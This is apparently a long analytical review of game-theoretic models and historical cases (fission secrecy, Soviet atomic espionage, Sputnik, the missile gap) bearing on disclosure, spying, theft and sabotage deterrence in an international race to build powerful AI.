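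Green and Long's conditions give reasons both for and against a demonstration here. A model that quickly finds new flaws can replace the ones that a demonstration uses up, so its owner loses less by revealing some. But a rival with a good model of its own could find and fix the flaws in its systems faster after the warning. The attacker would lose most by demonstrating its capability to a rival that was nearly its equal.

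Rivals can learn little about a state's intentions from any of these demonstrations. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models have such broad abilities that a civilian model is cheap to adapt for military use, which makes it harder to judge why a state is developing one. Rivals may also see government intentions in a company's achievement. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as evidence of American state power.

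### Showing strength without inviting an attack

A successful display of strength may frighten a rival into striking first. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could avoid this by convincing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage. They find costly signals much harder to use for this purpose.

Sunk costs fail to reassure a rival because an aggressive state gains more from avoiding an attack than a well-meaning one does. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 20 to Arden if it intends to behave well, and 100 if it plans to dominate Brell later. A well-meaning Arden would give up as much as 20 to reassure Brell, but an aggressive one would give up that much too. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

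A tied-hands signal works only if the penalty for breaking a promise is greater than what an aggressive state could gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties are large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have little leverage over a state that has become dominant. A government's aims can also change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke its word, though this has little precedent.

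Arden could also build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. Brell would then need to verify that the known systems are as Arden describes them and that no others exist. This would create the same conflict between inspection and secrecy as in arms control.

Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when the rival is uncertain. Suppose Brell sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 40 percent chance that Arden would get it and a 50 percent chance that Arden would use it against Brell. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 10 percent, and a modest reassurance about Arden's aims might be enough to keep Brell from attacking. If an impressive demonstration raises each of the first two figures to 80 percent, the danger rises to 32 percent. To bring it back to 10 percent, Arden would have to convince Brell that the chance of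 aggression was only about 16 percent.

### When a rival gives up and when it hurries

The same display can make one rival give up and another hurry, depending on what each believed beforehand and how much it minds losing. In the table, staying in the race again lowers Brell's payoff by 0.15. Hurrying lowers it by another 0.07 and improves Brell's odds as much as the cut in safety that raised one of two evenly matched states' chance of winning to 60 percent. As before, winning rather than losing is worth 1 to a mild rival and 2 to a hostile one.

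| Brell's chance of winning, as it sees it | Its chance if it hurries | Mild rival | Hostile rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | Stays in at its usual pace | Stays in at its usual pace |
| 50% | 60% | Hurries | Hurries |
| 10% | 14% | Gives up | Hurries |
| 2% | 3% | Gives up | Gives up |

If Brell thought it was comfortably ahead and a demonstration shows that the two are level, it starts to hurry. If it thought they were level and learns that it has only a one in ten chance of winning, a mild Brell gives up but a hostile one keeps hurrying. To make a hostile Brell give up, Arden would have to convince it that the race was almost hopeless. That may be difficult in AI, where a rival can hope to find a new method or steal a model, and an exaggerated claim may only convince it that the race is close. Brell can also hurry by taking less care instead of spending more, which makes a failed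 attempt to discourage it more dangerous.

Even a rival that accepts it is behind may refuse to make concessions. *Goliath's Curse (2010)* argues that a powerful state tends to underestimate how much giving in would hurt its target's reputation, so it offers too little in return. Its example is the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. By the same logic, a state that is behind in AI might keep racing because it expects each concession to invite another demand.

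A demonstration may also improve the rival's chances directly. If Brell wasn't sure that a system was possible, seeing one work removes that doubt and may save it years of searching in the wrong place. A hostile Brell that would have given up with a 2 percent chance will hurry if it learns enough from the demonstration to raise that chance to 10 percent.

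## When spying pays, and what it does to the race

A state that learns too little from what its rival discloses or demonstrates can spy instead, to find out the rival's position in the race or to steal know-how. Either kind of spying can change the target's behavior if the target suspects it.

### Paying for a look at the rival's plan

*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies games in which both players choose their strategies before play begins, but one can buy an unreliable report of the other's decision.

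Suppose Brell is considering a sprint. Arden has already settled whether it would match the sprint or yield.

| | Arden plans to match | Arden plans to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Brell sprints | Brell 0, Arden 0 | Brell 4, Arden 2 |
| Brell holds back | Brell 2, Arden 5 | Brell 2, Arden 5 |

If Brell thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Arden plans to match, sprinting blind is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. With a report that is right 90 percent of the time, Brell could sprint only when the report is "yield" and get 3.4 on average. So Brell should buy the report if it costs less than 0.2. The next table shows what the report is worth in other cases.

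| Chance that Arden plans to match, as Brell sees it | 70% accurate | 90% accurate | 100% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A report is worth paying for only if it could change Brell's decision. If Brell is already 80 percent sure of Arden's plan, a report that is wrong three times in ten won't change the decision, so it is useless even if it is free.

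Solan and Yariv find that in most two-by-two games the price affects whether the spy buys information but not which information it buys. A spy that buys then acts as if the report were certain, as Brell does here by sprinting whenever the report is "yield".

### Why a target may gain from being seen

Without spying, Arden's threat to match a sprint is not credible, because once Brell has sprinted, Arden gets 2 by yielding and 0 by matching. Brell therefore sprints, and Arden yields and gets 2. But if Brell could see Arden's plan perfectly and for free, Arden would plan to match, Brell would hold back, and Arden would get 5.

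Imperfect spying can bring Arden part of this gain. With a 90 percent accurate report that costs 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which Arden plans to match 20 percent of the time, and Brell buys the report 48 percent of the time and otherwise sprints without it. Arden's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.14, while Brell's falls from 4 to 3.2, so Brell would be better off if everyone knew it couldn't spy.

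Economists describe the same situation for a firm deciding whether to enter a market where an established firm might start a price war. In *Games with Espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 1998), an earlier version of the work, when espionage is cheap enough, some established firms fight the newcomer and others accommodate it.

The result holds only if Arden sticks to its plan after Brell sprints. If Arden can quietly reverse the plan, a stolen copy proves little. Governments usually can reverse their plans, so being spied on is more likely to help a government deter a rival when the rival sees something hard to undo, such as chips already bought.

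What the target knows about the spy also matters. *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano, 2014) finds that when an established firm and its rival both know how accurate the rival's spying is, the established firm benefits from it, and benefits more as the accuracy rises, while the rival is worse off with a relatively accurate system. If only the rival knows the accuracy, it benefits from a good system. A state with excellent intelligence therefore has a reason to hide how good that intelligence is, even when the information is about something harmless.

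It is hard for a state to use what its spies learn without revealing that it is spying. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy that can act boldly on what it hears and give itself away, or hold back so that its target becomes less suspicious. As suspicion fades, the target is more likely to send truthful messages, and acting boldly becomes more tempting. In an AI race, if a state that was behind doubled its spending the week after a rival's secret breakthrough, the rival would have good reason to suspect spying.

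Human spies can also change sides. *An Economic Analysis of Military Intelligence* (Ho, 2007) considers a state that suspects its rival has a new weapon and hires a spy to find out. If the spy finds the weapon, he can offer the rival his silence for a fee. Suppose knowing about the weapon is worth 6 to Brell, but keeping Brell ignorant is worth 8 to Arden. Arden can then outbid Brell, and the spy tells Brell that there is no weapon. So when a single source reports nothing worrying, that is weak evidence that a rival has nothing to hide. One of Ho's remedies is to make spies compete, since Arden would then have to buy off all of them.

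### When the target suspects nothing

If Arden doesn't know that Brell is spying, it can't use the spying to show Brell a threat. Armstrong and colleagues did not study this case, but their formulas for a race without luck extend to it. Suppose Arden knows only its own capability and chooses its safety as it would under private information. Brell knows its own capability and secretly learns Arden's, then works out what Arden will do and picks its best response.

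| | Bitter rivals, wide spread (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | Milder rivals, narrow spread (*e* = 0.5, µ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Brell's chance of winning | 75% | 67% |
| Disaster risk if neither spies | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Disaster risk if Brell spies unnoticed | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Disaster risk if both know both positions | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Brell wins far more often even though it has stolen nothing it could build with. When it is moderately behind, it can see exactly how much safety it must give up to overtake Arden. When it is well ahead, it can see how careful it can be without losing its lead. For the bitter rivals, these two effects on the risk cancel out, but Arden's expected payoff falls from 0.33 to 0.17.

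These figures exaggerate the advantage of spying, because in a race without luck, a spy that knows both positions also knows who will win. Still, they show that one-sided spying need not have the same effect as openness. Among bitter rivals, public knowledge adds danger because both sides react to a narrow gap, and here only Brell can react.

### What theft does to research

When a spy takes know-how, the target gains less from its research and may do less of it. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models this with two firms. Firm A looks for a breakthrough that may not be possible, and becomes more pessimistic the longer it searches without success. Firm B can't make the breakthrough itself, but it can pay for a chance to infiltrate A and, if it succeeds, learn whatever A learns. Both firms then race to turn the breakthrough into a product, and the first to finish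 takes the whole prize. A never finds out whether it has a spy inside.

A stops searching when its belief that the breakthrough is possible falls to

*p* = *k* / η*V*

Here *k* is the cost of research, η is how quickly a possible breakthrough tends to arrive (earlier it stood for enmity), and *V* is the breakthrough's value to A. The more likely A thinks B is to be watching, the lower *V* is and the sooner A gives up.

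With the numbers from one of the paper's examples and a prize of 2, the breakthrough is worth 0.95 to A if A is sure that nobody is spying and 0.63 if A is sure that B is. A initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the breakthrough is possible. A finds it 27 percent of the time if A rules out spying, 19 percent if A sees a 50 percent chance of spying, and 5 percent if A is certain of spying.

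B's decision depends in turn on A's, because B gains little from infiltrating a firm that is about to give up and more from one that will search for a long time. A bigger prize encourages A to search but also B to spy. Solving the paper's equations for the same example shows how these two effects combine.

| Prize | Chance that B infiltrates A | Chance that A finds the breakthrough | The same chance if spying were impossible |
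|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 3% | 18% | 18% |
| 1.9 | 31% | 20% | 25% |
| 2.3 | 90% | 18% | 31% |

The largest prize would raise the chance of a breakthrough to 31 percent without spying, but when spying is possible it leads to no more research than the smallest prize. Chen and colleagues find that a bigger prize always leads to more spying, but whether it reduces research depends on how strongly B responds. If extra spying is expensive, a bigger prize can still increase research.

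A thief that can develop products faster is a greater threat, so firm A should do less research. The paper gives this explanation too, but its summary proposition states that faster development by either firm increases research. The equations support the explanation, so the proposition appears to be wrong.

Theft may also delay research without reducing it in the long run. In another version, B can look inside A only once and could then finish the product immediately. If B looks too early, there is nothing to steal, and if it looks too late, A has already finished. A slows down while B might look, then returns to full speed.

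It isn't obvious how this applies to states. A firm that loses the race gets nothing, whereas a hostile state also minds that its rival has won. If A in the example counted B's victory as a loss of 2 and was sure that B was watching, a breakthrough would be worth slightly less than nothing to A, so it wouldn't search. But this is only because B can't make the breakthrough alone. If Brell has its own research laboratories, Arden gains little by stopping and would probably spend more on secrecy instead.

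Because of the same assumption, the model can't show whether thieves neglect their own research. The record of East German industrial spying is better evidence on that question.

### Whether theft makes the race more dangerous

A slower search for breakthroughs might make a race safer, but theft can also make it more dangerous. Theft narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals, which in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues leaves the leader less room to be careful. Even if nothing has leaked, a leader that suspects theft may become less careful because it thinks its lead is smaller than it is.

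Theft can also increase enmity. When two states know they are exactly level and decisiveness is 7, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the safety each chooses from 0.57 to 0.48. It is hard to say how often spying has this effect. Governments mostly assume that others spy on them, so a routine case may change little. Finding an unsuspected spy in an especially sensitive post would probably damage relations more.

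This seems a strong case for making counter-espionage a priority, but a leader can use its lead to be careful only if it knows it is ahead. If nobody could spy, a cautious government might assume that its rival was at least level and cut safety to keep up, or consider more drastic steps, such as an attack.

States can keep their methods secret while letting each other see roughly how capable their systems are. A leader would then know it was ahead without spying, and theft would only shrink its lead. But rivals have reasons to doubt what a state reports about itself, and they may trust only what they learn by spying.

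So the argument against theft doesn't apply equally to spying on a rival's position in the race. Spying on position may make a real leader more careful, although in a close race between bitter rivals it could do the opposite. Stolen know-how has no similar safety benefit unless it includes safety methods. It may be difficult to allow spying on position while preventing theft, because an agent close enough to judge a project's progress may also be able to copy its methods.

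### A leaky project or a sealed one

A state that could stop all theft might be attacked instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If rivals can steal from the American project, they can keep pace and the United States loses its lead. If they can't, they may attack before the project is finished, because they would otherwise be at America's mercy.

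For example, suppose losing the race would do Brell 100 units of harm. Brell could attack Arden's project, which would cut Arden's chance of winning by 60 percent but do Brell 30 units of harm, mostly from the risk of a wider war.

- If the project is sealed and Arden has an 80 percent chance of winning, the attack saves Brell 48. That is more than it costs, so Brell attacks.
- If Brell can steal enough to hold Arden's chance at 45 percent, the attack saves only 27, so Brell goes on stealing instead.

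The dilemma depends on know-how being easier to protect than information about how close a project is to success. An attack becomes likely when a rival can see that a project is close to success but can't copy it. If Arden could hide both, Brell wouldn't know when to attack. Katzke and Futerman think hiding both is unrealistic, since Brell would notice a project of that size from its energy use, buildings, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. They don't think Arden could fully protect its know-how either, given that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Extreme security might also put off the best researchers, and concentrating the work in a few places would make it easier to attack.

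They see two other ways to avoid a war. Rivals might not have realised how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. Or rivals might think they have a good enough chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The paper concludes that both states should prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its illustrative payoffs, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. The other two payoffs seem to be printed the wrong way round, since the argument works only if a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those values, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite poor intelligence about the rival would be enough to justify restraint.

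This is the weakest step in the argument. If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, some governments might value racing alone at 12 rather than 2. They would then race regardless of what they expected their rival to do, and only a reliable way of catching and punishing them would change that. Katzke and Futerman would answer that racing alone can't be worth so much, because it risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home, but this would deter only governments that believed it.

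### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence will either control it, which endangers its rivals, or lose control of it, which endangers everyone. Either outcome gives its rivals a reason to sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks. If every state expects this, the threat alone may stop any of them from trying.

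The threat of sabotage works only if rivals would detect the project in time. Suppose a bid for superintelligence is worth 30 to Arden if it succeeds, and costs Arden 10 if Brell sabotages it. To deter Arden, Brell must stop at least 75 percent of such bids. If nine out of ten sabotage attempts work, Brell has to detect at least 83 percent of bids.

False alarms make deterrence harder. If Brell also attacks harmless projects, Arden has less to gain by keeping its projects harmless.

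| Chance that Brell mistakes a harmless project for a bid | Share of real bids that Brell must detect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 50% | 96% |

Good intelligence therefore means recognising harmless work as well as dangerous work. This is hard because satellite images can't show what a data centre is used for. Brell would also need to know whether the work could continue somewhere else after the sabotage.

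Acting on the intelligence also carries a risk. Sabotage is a bold action of the kind Bils and colleagues describe, so it could show Arden how Brell has been watching. Arden might then close the leak, making its next project harder for Brell to detect. Brell may hesitate to risk its best source over a project that might turn out to be harmless, and if Arden expects Brell to hesitate, the threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent.

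Hiding better may not protect a state either. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) model a weak state that wants a nuclear bomb and a strong one that spies on it and may attack. The weak state can open its facilities to inspection, or refuse and try to disrupt the spying. The better it is at disruption, the worse off it is and the more likely it is to accept inspection. This is probably because a rival that knows a state can hide well is less reassured when it finds nothing. In an AI race, this suggests that a state whose rivals were ready to sabotage it might prefer some transparency, as long as it didn't also reveal how to stop its project.

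A more basic objection is that governments may not carry out the threat against a nuclear-armed rival, as Rendall and colleagues suspect. The opposite worry is that they would, and that a limited attack would grow into a war. Katzke and Futerman note that an attack could become more likely because the attacker might hope to avoid full retaliation by using cyber or conventional weapons.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, bases its case on a prediction about how states will behave anyway. It argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent threat to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja want to use stabilising measures to manage that impulse.

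This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the proposal would create the danger of sabotage, since that danger may exist whether or not anyone endorses it. But the proposal still requires intelligence, because a state will act only on a threat it perceives, and progress from better methods rather than bigger data centres may give little warning. Deterrence therefore seems more plausible against a huge construction project than against an unexpected discovery inside an existing laboratory.

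### Why states ignore spying that they detect

*Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) explains why a state that catches a spy may prefer to say nothing, despite the damage that theft can do. In the paper's model, each of two states has a spy service in the other. In every period, a service chooses how much to spy, from 0 to 1. That number is also the harm to the target and the chance that the target finds out. A target that finds out can end all spying on both sides, but this damages relations. If it overlooks the spying, it keeps a benefit α from trade and other cooperation.

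If each player values the next period at δ times this one, the most spying a target will overlook is

*x* = α(1 − δ) / δ(1 − α)

Suppose δ is 0.8 and good relations are worth 0.5. The target then tolerates spying of up to 0.25. A service that stays within this limit gains 0.25 in every period, which is worth 1.25 in total. If it spied as hard as it could, it would gain only 1 before the target shut it down, so it stays within the limit.

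If good relations are worth only 0.3, the target tolerates 0.11. Staying within that limit is worth 0.54 to the service, so it takes all it can and the arrangement collapses. At this value of δ, the arrangement survives only if relations are worth at least 0.44. Bin Oslan and Johnson conclude that friendly states are more likely than enemies to cover up each other's spying. They also find that the arrangement is harder to sustain when players are patient, because a patient target gives more weight to future losses and tolerates less.

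Their example is Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom an American court convicted of trying to steal aviation secrets. The United States prosecuted him but did not cut its economic ties with China. They suggest that his spying was too damaging and careless to overlook, but that trade was too valuable to give up.

A government has less to gain from continuing the arrangement if it suffers politically at home when its own spies are caught. In the example where relations are worth 0.5, a penalty of 0.2 on the same scale is enough to end the arrangement. Publicity about spying in an AI race could therefore make both governments less tolerant, even if neither was spying more than before.

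Bin Oslan and Johnson also recommend punishing every spy who is caught rather than only the worst offenders, which they say keeps spying at a lower level. But when the arrangement would otherwise collapse, their formula gives a negative punishment, so punishing every spy can't rescue it. This is because punishing each spy also harms the government that does it, so that government gets less out of normal relations and tolerates less spying. Punishing only those who go too far can work. With relations worth 0.3, a punishment of about 0.17 would persuade the services to restrain themselves.

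In the model, all-out spying yields only as much as several periods of moderate spying. It may yield more in AI, since a thief who copied a leading AI model's weights would get years of work at once. If all-out spying brought the service 3 instead of 1, good relations would have to be worth at least 0.71 to keep the service within the limit. States that have overlooked each other's ordinary espionage for decades may find that harder once a single theft could decide the race.

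## The historical record: atomic bombs, missiles, satellites and stolen industrial secrets

The race for the atomic bomb is probably the closest precedent for a race to build powerful AI. Between 1939 and 1949, its participants published discoveries, kept them secret, stole them and finally displayed them, and each choice affected how fast others moved.

### From publication to silence

In January 1939, physicists around the world heard that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released enough new neutrons to cause further fissions, there would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question.

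Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's plan and how physicists responded. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would see the results privately. Physicists at Columbia University held back their evidence that fission releases neutrons, and leading British scientists offered their support.

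But a French team under Frédéric Joliot had just published the same finding, and it refused to withhold the next one. The team believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact. If others published first, it might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American press release had wrongly claimed that scientists in Washington already had the French result, which made secrecy look pointless. Szilard argued that the Columbia group should stay silent anyway, because Joliot would have to agree to secrecy once the group knew his results and he didn't know theirs. Szilard lost the argument, and Columbia published too.

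In April 1939 the French team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research, and the news may also have encouraged early Soviet work. Publication therefore sped up the race because governments learned that the technology might work, although they learned very little about how far their rivals had got.

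Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. In the United States this did not happen until the following summer. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design, and persuaded a Princeton physicist to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, which the physicist had not realised. Then in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, who had missed the connection with bombs, published the first step of that route. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Within weeks Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided, with no government involvement, what the journals could print.

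This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues that American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing major fission results as late as 1942. They treat early publication as a sign that states put safety first while the outcome was uncertain, and they link the later secrecy to growing confidence that a bomb would work. Confidence was low at first, with estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium a bomb needed ranging from one pound to 44 tons, and it did grow. But enmity was growing too. France was falling to the German army, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but that the country was now practically at war. Greater enmity may explain the secrecy just as well as greater confidence. Publication also doesn't show that scientists were being careful, since it brought governments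 into the race in 1939.

The most important secret may have been a measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and in spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that carbon would work. Later that year, German scientists wrongly concluded that it would not. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy also slowed Soviet scientists and the British, who were about to become America's partners. Both neglected carbon at first.

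### What the silence told Soviet physicists

Scientists who suddenly stop publishing attract attention. During the war, a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had no new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. The story appears in The New York Review of Books, in a review of work by the historian David Holloway. Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, though it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

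In 1940 Flerov and a colleague found that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, recalled that the complete lack of an American response to this finding helped convince the Soviets that the United States was working on a bomb. His recollection comes at third hand, from a book by Herbert York quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books.

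Flerov's inference is a small real-life case of unravelling, in which a rival draws conclusions from silence. He could make it because American physicists had published freely until then. The silence told him that a project existed, but not how far it had progressed or what methods it used. The Americans might have hidden the project for longer if they had kept publishing unimportant papers. Breit's committee did clear some harmless ones, but Flerov still noticed the gap.

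Soviet leaders had a better source in their spies. Soon after the German invasion of June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported that Britain and the United States were making a large-scale effort to develop a fission weapon. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, explains that people had previously assumed nobody could build one in the foreseeable future. Yet Stalin started only a small programme, in late 1942 or early 1943. The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* includes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, pleads for more support.

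Stalin made the bomb a high-priority industrial project only after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. He set up a special committee on 20 August 1945, and by the late 1940s the industry employed hundreds of thousands of people, including construction workers. The bombing seems to have sped up the Soviet effort far more than either the silence or the stolen reports did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the Soviet Union was fighting Germany until May 1945 and had few resources to spare.

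### Racing against a rival that had dropped out

Fear of a German bomb drove the early British and American work. Germany had excellent physicists, but Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, later complained that public interest in atomic physics before the war had been negligible in Germany compared with the United States, Britain and France (quoted in Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*). By mid-1942 the German authorities had decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb, but the Americans didn't know this. By 1944 the cost of the Manhattan Project had reached 0.4 percent of US national income.

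In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was far from having a bomb. A Soviet mission that included Flerov reached much the same conclusion in 1945. The Alsos finding did not slow the Manhattan Project. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left because the reason for the work had gone. The rest carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945, and the government used two against Japan in August. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's view that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even when Germany was clearly going to lose.

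So a wrong belief about a rival helped to start the race, but correcting it did not end the race. By late 1944 the government had spent most of the money and had another enemy to use the weapon against. The same information in 1942 might have had more effect. Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail can't settle the matter, since he made it with hindsight and had no say over the project. (Emery-Xu and colleagues have him writing it to President Roosevelt, but they cite a magazine from 1947, two years after Roosevelt died.)

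The Soviet biological weapons programme may be a second case. It operated in closed cities that most maps left out. Its scientists said that fear of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put progress before safety. The United States had publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviets had no way to verify this and assumed that the work was continuing in secret. In 1979 (1982 according to Emery-Xu and colleagues), anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The accident is one of the few examples of a secret weapons race causing the kind of disaster that worries the modellers, though on a far smaller scale.

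### How much time the spies saved

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a copy of the Nagasaki bomb, whose design it had obtained from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, estimates that spying sped up the Soviet programme by a year or two.

A stolen design may not have been worth even this much. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, which no document could supply. Trouble with the reactor that made its plutonium delayed the test by eighteen months, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. The spying is supposed to have saved about the same amount of time. Soviet scientists also had to check what they received in case it was wrong or a trick. Still, the stolen material probably saved them from some false starts, and it gave their political leaders confidence that the design would work.

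Some of the information was not secret by then. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project. APS News (2024) describes a document showing that by April 1946 the army wanted to release useful scientific information to the public where it could do so safely. It is hard to separate what the Soviets gained through theft from what they could have read in published sources.

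Historians had little Soviet evidence until after the Cold War. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a 1996 conference at Dubna where participants in the Soviet programme and Russian historians gave almost all of the hundred or so papers. Scientists from the programme have reason to stress their own discoveries, and retired intelligence officers have reason to stress the secrets they stole. The estimate that spying saved one or two years is therefore an informed guess about how long the programme would have taken without it.

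The spying's effect on the United States is easier to see. The Soviets knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project, and this narrowed the American lead without Washington noticing, so it expected the Soviet bomb to take longer than it did. The first Soviet test surprised the United States into speeding up, and five months later President Truman announced that the country would develop a hydrogen bomb.

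### Hydrogen bombs and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues' view that the hydrogen bomb tests were meant to deter rivals fits the Soviet test better than the American one. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952 but said only that it had carried out experiments related to such weapons, and it didn't describe the explosion publicly until 1954. The device weighed more than 60 tons, too much for any aircraft to carry, so the purpose of the test was to find out whether the design worked.

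Several days before the Soviet test of August 1953, by contrast, the Soviet leader Georgy Malenkov announced that the Americans had lost their monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet bomb was small enough for an aircraft to carry, but it had less than a twentieth of the power of the American device and used a more limited design. American scientists could work out some of this from the fallout, so the test revealed more than Malenkov intended.

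If either test was meant to deter further work, it failed. The Soviets had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the 1940s. The United States tested a far more powerful bomb in 1954, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the more advanced type in 1955. The tests may still have made each side more reluctant to start a war, but that is a different aim from persuading a rival to stop its research.

Sputnik is a clearer example of a demonstration speeding up a race. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced plans to launch a satellite, so each knew of the other's programme. But the Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American project, Vanguard, a low priority. After the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, Eisenhower made the project urgent. A Vanguard rocket exploded at launch in December. The United States reached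 orbit at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

The United States launched its first satellite on an army rocket that the government had previously passed over in favour of Vanguard. It could respond quickly because it already had this unused capability, and it was closer behind the Soviet Union than its record of delays suggested. The race then widened into the competition to reach the Moon, and NASA received over 4 percent of the federal budget between 1964 and 1966.

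Sputnik was difficult to dismiss because anyone with the right radio could hear it. It was also a convincing sign of military strength, since the rocket that launched it was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a type that could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. But it couldn't show how many of these missiles the Soviet Union had.

### The missiles Khrushchev didn't have

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took advantage of this by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that the United States would think itself far behind and give way to Soviet demands. The US Air Force had already privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviets could have hundreds of ICBMs as early as 1959. Other American agencies made lower estimates, but the idea of a "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

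The boast backfired, because the United States sped up instead of giving way. In 1961, photographs from American spy satellites led intelligence analysts to cut their estimates of Soviet ICBMs sharply. The Soviet Union turned out to have 4, while the United States had 40.

Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to the belief that the Soviets were ahead, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. By their own figures, the United States had 40 missiles when it learned that it was ahead and more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built about 96 percent of them afterwards. The earlier fear had started programmes that were hard to stop, and politicians who had campaigned on the missile gap weren't keen to cancel them. Planners also worried about what the Soviets might build next. Still, the build-up didn't slow after the United States learned of its lead, which is evidence against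 the idea that a state relaxes when it knows it is ahead.

In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead. He wanted to stop Khrushchev from using his bluff to pressure West Berlin. A year later Khrushchev placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and some historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed. If so, the Soviet Union gambled after its rival made the gap public, as hostile laggards do in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

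### A failed exchange and a hidden programme

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany tried to exchange naval information by agreement. In 1909 the British navy suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up battleship construction and might have 17 or more of the newest type by 1912, rather than the 13 it admitted to. After a public outcry, Britain ordered eight battleships that year instead of four. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger order, later wrote that the secret German ships had never existed.

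Britain's ignorance therefore hurt Germany, which should have welcomed a way to correct it. Britain suggested that each country's naval attachés inspect ships under construction in the other's shipyards, but Germany refused. In later talks both sides agreed in principle to exchange building plans but never did. Germany wanted any naval deal to include a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war, and Britain refused because this would have damaged its relations with France and Russia. A confrontation over Morocco in 1911 made matters worse.

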